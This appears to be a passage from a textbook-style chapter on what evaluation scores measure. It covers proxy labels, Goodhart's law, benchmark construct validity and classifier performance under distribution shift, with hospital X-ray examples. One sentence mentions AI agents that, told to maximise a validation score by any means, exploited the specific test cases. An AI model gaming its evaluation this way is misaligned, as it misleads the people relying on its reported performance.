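Everything so far has assumed that the labels are correct. But the hospital often wants to know something nobody can observe directly, such as how much care a patient needs, so developers have to pick something measurable in its place. Social scientists call the unobserved quantity a construct. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) defines construct validity as the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture.

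The best-known failure of this kind in medicine involved an algorithm that many American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

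The algorithm was meant to identify medical need, but its developers trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median risk score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year and white patients had costs of $4,995. Anyone who checked the algorithm's calibration against actual costs would have found little bias.

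Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the risk scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated their need. Their costs were probably lower partly because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

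To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a selection that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring health by the number of chronic conditions, which is also a proxy, though a closer one.

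The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, reports that this check used national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and Optum then tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84% according to Nature and 86% according to Chicago Booth. The original findings are not evidence about how any current product behaves.

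Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because the cost prediction was only one of many elements in the decision, including the doctor's expertise. This is a fair point about the programme as a whole, but according to the study's data, the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had kept its enrolment rate at each level of risk but chosen patients at random.

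### What happens when a proxy becomes a target

Cost had some merit as a proxy, because sicker patients do cost more on average and part of the programme's aim was to save money. But a proxy can track a goal well across a whole population and much less well among the cases that score highest on the proxy. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

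Suppose that a patient's cost is the sum of need and access to care, and that these are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Across all patients, cost and need have a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Among the 3% of patients with the highest costs, the correlation is only about 0.33. These patients tend to have both high need and unusually good access, because either one raises cost. Even when nobody cheats, selecting hard on a proxy also selects for the part of it that is unrelated to the goal.

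Obermeyer and colleagues came close to showing this experimentally in a real single-task system. They trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of held-out patients that each model ranked highest. The patients selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for those selected by a model that predicted chronic conditions, so training on cost gave better results as measured by cost. But only 14.1% of the cost model's selection were Black, against 26.7% for the other model. The models' predictions were highly correlated overall, so an overall comparison would have greatly understated how much the choice of target affected which patients reached the top 3%.

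This experiment compares two targets at one time, so it does not show people changing their behaviour to suit a measure, which many writers mean when they cite Goodhart's law. The AI agents that Bertran and colleagues told to maximise a validation score by any means come closer to showing this, but they exploited a particular set of test cases. The hospital algorithm, by contrast, would have selected the wrong patients even with unlimited test data, because the data would still have measured cost.

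### Checking what a test measures

Psychologists have long had ways to check construct validity when no one can observe the construct directly. Convergent validity requires different measurements of the same thing to agree, and discriminant validity requires measurements of different things to agree less. If two tests of "reasoning" rank people differently, or a test of reasoning ranks them exactly as a vocabulary test does, the tests may be flawed or reasoning may not be one thing.

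Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 56 benchmarks for language models. They tested 53 models on capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and on safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. After setting aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, they calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should have produced the most similar rankings.

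The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but often as closely across subjects as within them, so a "knowledge" score and a "reasoning" score may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed weakly or not at all. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted agreement more strongly than a shared subject.

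BBQ is a widely reported test of social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, with "not answerable" as the correct choice. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. By contrast, a test of excessive refusal tracked excessive refusal much more closely than it tracked any capability.

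Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several things that don't necessarily occur together. A single general ability could also make the capability benchmarks look alike. Validity checks can conflict, as they did when Zhu used 96 configurations of recent language models to test whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure something distinct from general test-taking. The professional benchmarks did not form a separate statistical group, but several underlying factors predicted their scores better than one general factor did.

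All the models in these studies were general-purpose, so the findings apply to single-task systems only by analogy. Pneumonia is a much clearer target than reasoning, and a hospital's X-ray test is unlikely to measure an unrelated skill. But a hospital could run a similar check if it had several X-ray classifiers and a set of patients with both radiologists' readings and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. It could rank the classifiers by their agreement with the readings, and again by their agreement with the diagnoses. If the two rankings differed widely, at least one set of labels would be a poor stand-in for the disease. Even if the rankings matched closely, only a trial could show whether using a classifier improves patients' outcomes.

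Such checks are far from routine. Zhu cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

### The case for a fixed metric

A fixed metric still has advantages that an expert's unaided judgement lacks. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that benchmarks remove the ambiguity of subjective evaluation and let researchers compare methods directly and keep the ones that work. Shared data and code also let other people check a result. On this view, a partial metric is much better than none, because researchers who redefined success with each new system could not tell whether the field was making progress.

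The gene-perturbation study supports this argument. Because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could run every method on the same public data and calculate the same errors, they could show that the deep learning models did worse than addition. If each group had judged its own predictions by eye, the weakness might have gone unnoticed for longer.

But a fixed metric makes systems comparable only on what it measures. Nguyen himself warns that slightly changing the set of benchmark tasks can change how the methods rank, and that different implementations of the same algorithm can perform differently. Even if two hospitals reproduced Classifier B's 94% accuracy exactly, buying it could still be a mistake for both.

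The hospital can avoid part of this problem by publishing the numbers of misses and false alarms along with the accuracy. Readers can then still compare accuracy with earlier years, and anyone who disagrees that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms can redo the calculation with a different ratio. A poor choice of label is harder to correct afterwards. Obermeyer and colleagues could test the algorithm against patients' health only because the hospital had kept diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

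## What can a score say about inputs from another distribution?

The hold-out bound applies to future patients only if their X-rays come from the same distribution as the test images. Suppose a second hospital wants to buy the hypothetical X-ray classifier, which correctly classifies about 94% of the first hospital's films. The second hospital has different patients, machines and doctors, and nobody has labelled any of its films. Researchers call the distribution behind the training and test data the source, the distribution of inputs in use the target, and any difference between them distribution shift.

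### Three kinds of shift

Researchers distinguish kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs | The probability of each label, given the input | The second hospital takes half its films with portable scanners, compared with 5% at the first, but identical films are equally likely to show pneumonia at either. |
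| Label shift | How often each label occurs | The distribution of inputs, given the label | Fewer patients have pneumonia in summer, but the disease looks the same on film as it does in winter. |
| Concept shift | The probability of each label, given the input | Possibly everything else | The second hospital diagnoses pneumonia only after a positive laboratory test, so some films that the first would label "pneumonia" count as "no pneumonia" there. |

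Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. Label shift usually rules out covariate shift, because a change in how common the disease is changes how likely a patient with a doubtful film is to have it. Suppose a certain kind of film is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. A patient with such a film has a 50% chance of pneumonia if 20% of patients have the disease, but only about a 4% chance if 1% do.

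### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest kind to handle, because sensitivity and specificity do not change. Both are 94% for this classifier. For 10,000 patients, the expected results are:

| | 20% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 1,880 | 94 |
| False alarms | 480 | 594 |
| Missed cases | 120 | 6 |
| Correctly cleared | 7,520 | 9,306 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
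| Share of alarms that are correct | 80% | 14% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but the share of alarms that are false rises from one in five to six in seven. This is because there are far more healthy patients for each ill one, and the classifier still flags 6% of the healthy ones. It recognises pneumonia as well as before. Its "no pneumonia" outputs have become more reliable, since only 6 of the 9,312 patients it clears are ill.

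Accuracy stays at exactly 94% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. For Classifier B, which has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 99%, accuracy would rise from 94% to almost 99%, while the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 95% to 43%.

The second hospital can also estimate how common pneumonia is without labelling any films. If a share p of its patients are ill, the classifier should flag 0.94p + 0.06(1 − p) of them, or 6% plus 0.88p. If it flags 6.88%, then p is 1%. Most of those flags are false, so a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity were 95% instead of 94%, the same flag rate would mean that about 2% of patients were ill.

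The calculation also depends on pneumonia looking the same at both hospitals. If it is rarer at the second because doctors there X-ray people with mild coughs, the ill patients probably have fainter shadows, and the sensitivity will be lower. The alarm rate can sometimes reveal this. A rate of 3% would be impossible under pure label shift, apart from sampling error, because the rate should be 6% even at a hospital with no ill patients. But a rate of 6.88% does not confirm the assumption.

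### Two worlds with the same score

Now suppose the second hospital has a new type of scanner, whose films are brighter than any the first hospital could produce. Imagine two worlds. In world A, a pale patch on a bright film indicates pneumonia, as it does on the first hospital's films. In world B, every bright film has the opposite of its world A label. The first hospital's films have the same labels in both worlds, so its developers would collect the same training set, train the same classifier and get the same score.

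If the classifier is wrong about a share e of the bright films in world A, it is wrong about a share 1 − e of them in world B, because the two worlds give each bright film opposite labels. A classifier with an error of 10% on these films in one world has an error of 90% in the other, and any classifier is wrong about at least half of them in at least one world. More films from the first hospital cannot show which world is real, since the worlds do not differ on those films. Unlabelled films from the second hospital cannot show it either, because the worlds differ only in the labels.

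The problem is limited to inputs that the source distribution cannot produce. If a tenth of the second hospital's films are bright and the rest follow the first hospital's distribution, the classifier's overall error is between about 5% and 15%.

Nobody expects to find world B in a hospital. Doctors know from medicine and physics that replacing a scanner does not reverse the appearance of pneumonia, and the score gives no further evidence for this. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example in which failure seems just as absurd. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rules "answer correctly" and "answer correctly if that pixel is red, and wrongly if it is yellow" fit the training data equally well.

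They trace the problem to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". People prefer "green" because it seems simpler, but Goodman replied that "green" would seem more complicated to people who had grown up with "grue". Any guarantee about new kinds of input therefore needs an assumption about which rules are plausible.

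### A bound on the target error

The best-known guarantee comes from domain adaptation, the field that studies how to use data from one distribution to make predictions on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a class H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ,

where d is the "HΔH-divergence" between the source and target inputs, and λ (lambda) is the combined error of the best single classifier in H on both distributions.

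H is the set of classifiers that the learning algorithm could have produced, such as every setting of one network's internal numbers. A test set estimates the first term, the source error.

The second term measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source films and some fraction of target films. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs. The divergence does not depend on the labels, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled films, in principle by training a program to tell the two hospitals' films apart.

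The classifier h* in H has the lowest total of source error and target error, and λ is that total. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well at both hospitals, so training at the first is unlikely to produce one that works at the second.

The proof compares h with h*. Whenever h is wrong about a target film, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target films. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source films plus half the divergence. They can disagree on a source film only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on source films is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If the source error is 6%, half the divergence is 8 points and λ is 5%, the target error is at most 19%.

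The second hospital cannot calculate λ, because λ includes the target error of h*, and measuring that error requires labels. λ might be small in world A and very large in world B, even though the labelled source films and unlabelled target films are the same in both. Ben-David and colleagues explicitly assume that some classifier does well on both distributions, and their bound is useful only when that is true.

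The divergence can also be too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose one classifier in H flags every bright film and another flags nothing. They never disagree at the first hospital, which has no bright films, but if all the second hospital's films are bright, they disagree on every one. Half the divergence is then 100 points, and the bound allows any error rate. Aaronson and colleagues call a small divergence an "overly strong" condition, which practical cases almost never satisfy.

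Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound. This term grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, and 2,000 unlabelled films from each hospital, the term alone exceeds 100 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to five points would take about two million films from each hospital.

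Developers sometimes try to reduce the divergence by training a network whose internal features look the same for both distributions. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample showing that such features and a low source error do not ensure a low target error, because inputs with the same features can need different labels in the two distributions.

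### What no learning method can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a cleverer algorithm cannot remove the need for a small divergence or a small λ if it has only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Learning can succeed when both are small. Having only one of them small is not enough, even if the shift is a pure covariate shift. For any learning method and any number of samples, there is a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of a target error of at least 50%.

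One of their examples shows why covariate shift adds so little. Suppose that inputs are points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Each classifier in H answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. With many points close together, these classifiers can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point is in both sets and so none has conflicting labels. But a classifier that is perfect on the source answers 0 on all or nearly all target points, so it gets them wrong.

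The same X-ray film hardly ever occurs twice. Covariate shift assumes that a given input has the same label probabilities in both distributions, so when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the samples, almost any labels are consistent with it. The assumption becomes useful only together with another one, such as that similar films have similar labels.

### Overlap and importance weighting

Importance weighting counts each source case in proportion to how common that kind of case is in the target relative to the source. It assumes that every kind of target input also occurs in the source, often enough to measure.

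In an earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 test films came from portable scanners, and the classifier got 60 of these wrong, along with 60 of the other 1,900. At the second hospital, 50% of films are portable instead of 5%, so each portable test film gets a weight of 10 and each other film a weight of about 0.53. The weighted error is about 32%, more than five times the original 6%. The margin also grows from 3 points to 7, because the estimate depends heavily on only 100 films.

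This estimate is correct only if the shift is a covariate shift and the portable films at one hospital are like those at the other. Without labels, the second hospital can count its portable films and compare other recorded properties, such as patients' ages, but it would have to diagnose some of the patients to confirm that similar films have the same diagnoses.

Developers can also use the weights to train a new classifier. The impossibility paper by Ben-David and colleagues gives an example in which the unchecked assumption determines whether this helps or harms. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All the target inputs are above 0.9, and the classifiers again output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7 because that gives the fewest source errors, so the classifier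 outputs 0 for every target input. Weighted training uses only the source cases above 0.9, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and the classifier outputs 1 for every target input. The developers have the same data whether or not the target labels match the source labels, but weighting reduces the target error from 100% to 0% if they match and raises it from 0% to 100% if concept shift has reversed them.

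Even when overlap holds, weak overlap increases the number of training cases needed. Aaronson and colleagues measure overlap by the lowest ratio of an event's frequency in the source to its frequency in the target, ignoring events that are very rare in the target. If the hospitals differ only in their share of portable films, the ratio is 5% to 50%, or one tenth, and their theorem requires roughly ten times as many training cases as without a shift. The bright films have a ratio of zero, so no number of training cases is enough for them. According to Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings in which most of these samples can be unlabelled target cases, which are often much cheaper to collect.

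### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues try to do without overlap between the two distributions on most of the input. They assume the correct rule is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few of the available features. In Goodman's riddle, "emeralds are green" depends only on the type of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date. A learner that considers only one-feature rules would never arrive at "grue".

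Suppose there are n features, and the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k of them. The theorem implies that, with enough training cases, any learned rule that fits them all will probably have a low error on every target distribution that matches the source on the features either rule uses, however the other features change. The number of cases needed grows with k log n, so adding many irrelevant features increases it only slightly.

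The match must include every feature that the learned rule uses, even those irrelevant to the true rule. Even a sparse rule that uses two features could reverse its answers when the top-left pixel turns yellow. Developers can see which features their rule uses and compare them across the two hospitals without labels, but they cannot see which features the true rule uses or be sure that there are only a few. A rule for X-rays is unlikely to depend on only a few pixels, because a single shadow covers many. A second version of the theorem therefore allows rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs. When no rule fits the labels perfectly, λ reappears in the guarantee.

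In the paper's experiment on 2024 census data, researchers trained simple models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested the models on 58,797 Texans. They varied how many of 711 columns of data the models used.

| Columns used (average) | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
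| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The Californian scores alone gave almost no reason to prefer 311 columns to 702, although the difference in Texas was more than nine points. The models with fewer columns also tended to avoid the columns that differed most between the states. Aaronson and colleagues say that this illustrates an association but does not verify their theorem's conditions, since nobody knows which features the true rule uses. They also needed the Texans' incomes to see the advantage of using about 100 columns.

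### Tests that can reject the new data

Another approach lets the learning algorithm decline to answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define an algorithm that receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, then either rejects the target data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, the classifier must have low target error. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must accept. The second condition prevents an algorithm from meeting the first by rejecting everything.

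One version of the algorithm calculates the average of each input variable, of each product of two variables, and so on up to products of some fixed size. It rejects if the target averages differ too much from the source averages. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source must also nearly agree on the target.

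Another version finds the inputs on which the rules consistent with the training data could disagree, and rejects if too many target inputs are among them. For the second hospital, it would refuse to certify the classifier if there were too many bright films that rules consistent with the first hospital's data could label differently.

Both versions allow any distribution of target inputs, but they require the labels at both hospitals to come from a single rule in a known, simple class, such as small decision trees or rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. This assumption excludes world B, and nobody can check that the target hospital's labels follow the rule without having target labels. If the labels fit no such rule exactly, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. They also assume that the source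 inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and this assumption can be at least partly checked.

Testable learning can take prohibitively long. For monotone rules, whose answer can change only from 0 to 1 as inputs increase, ordinary learning takes about 2^√n steps with n inputs, ignoring smaller factors, while testable learning takes about 2^n. With 100 inputs, ordinary learning takes roughly 1,000 steps and testable learning roughly 10^30.

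*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to some neural networks that predict numbers. The extension needs milder assumptions about the source inputs, such as that extreme values are very rare, and a limit on how extreme the labels can be in both distributions. The guarantee still includes λ. A rejection also doesn't prove that a classifier would fail, because the inputs may have changed in a way that doesn't affect the answers.

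### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, ask how badly a trained classifier could plausibly do. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first on source films and disagree with it on target films. The critic's predictions stand in for the unknown true labels in a bad case.

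The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the critic and the X-ray classifier disagree on target films minus the rate at which they disagree on source films. If they disagree on 5% of the first hospital's films and 20% of the second's, the discrepancy is 15 points. Adding the source error of 6% gives a limit of 21% on the target error. With 2,000 films from each hospital, the sampling margin at 95% confidence adds 6 points, which raises the limit to about 27%.

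The method assumes that the true labels do not produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg use simple critics, which are linear functions of features that the network has learned. If a simple critic can reverse the answers on every bright film while agreeing on all the others, the limit rises to around 100%, which is correct because the data do not exclude world B. If only a complicated rule could do this, Rosenfeld and Garg treat the reversal as too unlikely to consider.

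Rosenfeld and Garg report that the limit held "effectively 100% of the time" across many image datasets, including some in which accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few exceptions all involved one type of learned features. In their comparison, methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data did well on average but often overestimated it, especially after large shifts. These results are good evidence that the assumption holds for shifts like those in the datasets, but they cannot establish it for a particular hospital. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the limit, so checking it requires labels from that hospital.

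Labels from the second hospital also give a direct guarantee. If its doctors label 200 films, one from each of 200 randomly chosen patients, the hold-out bound gives a margin of 9.6 points around the measured error, without any assumption about how the two hospitals are related. This guarantee would apply to the second hospital's current patients, and a third hospital would have to label its own films.

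## How far do scores fall when the inputs change?

In theory, without labels or further assumptions, the X-ray classifier could be as accurate at the second hospital as at the first, or useless there. Experiments can narrow this range by measuring how accurate trained systems are on new, labeled data for the same task. The losses range from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points. Systems that do best on the old data usually do best on the new data too, with important exceptions.

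### Two rebuilt test sets

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the distribution the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from the same parent collection with the same mix of keywords, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the originals and paid crowdworkers to pick out those that showed the right object. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

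Every model lost accuracy, including the best and the worst:

| Test set | Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was about 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test set scored about 1.7 points higher on the new one.

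Chance cannot explain losses this large, because the sampling error for 10,000 images is only about one point. Later models lost the least, which is evidence against overfitting, the cause many researchers would have suspected after almost a decade of tuning models on the same test images. Overfitting should have hurt later models the most, because they were the product of more tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that an effect that lowered every model's score by the same amount would not show up in this comparison.

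The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed how easily the choice of images can change a test's difficulty. Each ImageNet candidate had a selection frequency, which is the share of crowdworkers who picked it as an example of its class. The researchers assembled three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the first and 3.2 points on the second, and rose by 2.1 points on the third. They used the first set for their main results because its average selection frequency was closest to the original images' average of 0.71.

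Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues disputed this match in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only about ten crowdworkers judged each image, so a mediocre photograph could reach a high frequency by luck. The Flickr candidates were on average less suitable than the images already in ImageNet, so more of them got through by luck, which made the new test set harder than expected from its measured frequencies. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. On either account, the new test set had a different distribution from the original, despite a careful attempt to reproduce it.

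These results describe models from 2018 and earlier, but newer designs, such as vision transformers, have mostly continued the pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared 219 models on the original and rebuilt ImageNet test sets and found that their accuracies still followed a single trend almost exactly. A model that scored 90% on the original images would score about 80% on the new ones if the line that Recht and colleagues fitted also held for that model.

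### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether this regularity held beyond rebuilt test sets. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, under many kinds of distribution shift. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the old distribution against its accuracy on the new one. In most cases the points lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation the line explains, is 1 for a perfect fit.

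| Task | What changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| Classifying satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Estimating the position of rendered objects | Lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations | 0.881 |

The figure for animals covers models first trained on ImageNet. Models trained only on the animal photographs followed a different line and fit it much less closely, with an R² of 0.536. For CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

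The lines are straight on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues had already suggested a simple model that would produce such lines, without claiming that it was the true explanation. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts a probit value back into a probability. Averaging over all the images gives

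accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill. Two test sets differ only in μ and σ, so on this scale accuracy on one is a linear function of accuracy on the other.

Suppose σ is 1 at both hospitals, but the average film at the second is harder by 1. Every classifier's score then falls by 1/√2, or about 0.71, on the probit scale. The X-ray classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to about 80%, and a rival's falls from 98% to about 91%, so the rival's lead grows from four points to about eleven. The same drop on the probit scale can therefore lower every model's accuracy while lowering it less for the better models.

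A score therefore carries information about other distributions. If classifiers follow a line, the one with the best score at the first hospital will also do best elsewhere. But the score does not show where the line is. To locate it, a second hospital would have to test some classifiers on its own labelled films, and it could use those films to test the classifier it wants to buy instead.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

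One of the exceptions is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples from hospitals that stain and photograph them differently. The task is to say whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

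Two classifiers can both reach 95% by using different features of the tissue, and a change of stain may disturb only one of them. A test set from the old hospitals will not show this difference if both sets of features work equally well there. Such classifiers do not fit the model of skill and difficulty, in which one number describes each classifier and the same images are hard for all of them.

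The relation can also reverse, so that models with higher scores do worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that improving the score eventually made performance on the new distribution worse in several datasets. They also point out that many studies of distribution shift keep only the models with the best scores on the old data. This selection leaves out the models that do best on the new data, so these studies cannot reveal the trade-off.

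Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced cases in which networks with higher accuracy on the old distribution had lower accuracy on the new one. In one experiment, they trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite images. In the training data, the type of object was spuriously correlated with the region of the world, and the researchers had corrupted labels at random with a probability of 0.5. The relation between the two accuracies was negative among networks that had memorised all the training data, including the wrong labels. It was positive when the labels were clean, despite the spurious correlation, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels.

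Their explanation is that a wrong label contradicts the real signal, so a classifier can reproduce it only by giving weight to irrelevant details of the image. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and output "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of n irrelevant features, and its highest total for any input is 10. In the new distribution, each of these features drops by 0.5 on average, with random variation of 1. By their theorem, the chance that an input with a "yes" output flips to "no" is at least

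1 − e^(−n(0.5 − 10/n)²/2).

That is 12% when n is 25, 89% when n is 50 and more than 99.9% when n is 100. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger training set contains more of them to memorise. In the simulations, larger training sets always raised accuracy on the old distribution, but lowered it on the new one if the labels were noisy.

Because the researchers added the noise themselves, these experiments do not show how often reversals happen in practice. They do suggest checking for warning signs before trusting a score in other settings. These include unreliable labels, a model that fits all of them, and features that predict the answer only where the developers collected their data.

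### Predicting accuracy without new labels

The second hospital has plenty of films but no labels, so a method that predicted accuracy from the films alone would be valuable. One approach, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the classifier's confidence. The classifier was 94% accurate at the first hospital, so ATC finds the confidence level that 94% of that hospital's films exceed. If only 85% of the second hospital's films exceed that level, ATC predicts an accuracy of 85%.

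*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on shifted data has a linear relationship with their accuracy on the original data, the rate at which two models agree tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so developers can estimate the line from unlabelled data.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely a method's ranking of the models matched the order of their true accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

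| New data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Animals at new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays from the worst-performing group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

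Earlier papers had most often tested these methods on artificial damage, which is also the easiest kind of shift. Methods based on agreement fail on the tissue samples because they rely on accuracy following a line, and there it does not. Those based on confidence fail when a model gives wrong answers with high confidence. Yu and colleagues give the example of a dataset of faces in which most blond people are women. Models tend to classify the blond men, with high confidence, as not blond.

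Even a perfect rank correlation would only help the hospital choose between classifiers. It would not show whether the best one was accurate enough to use.

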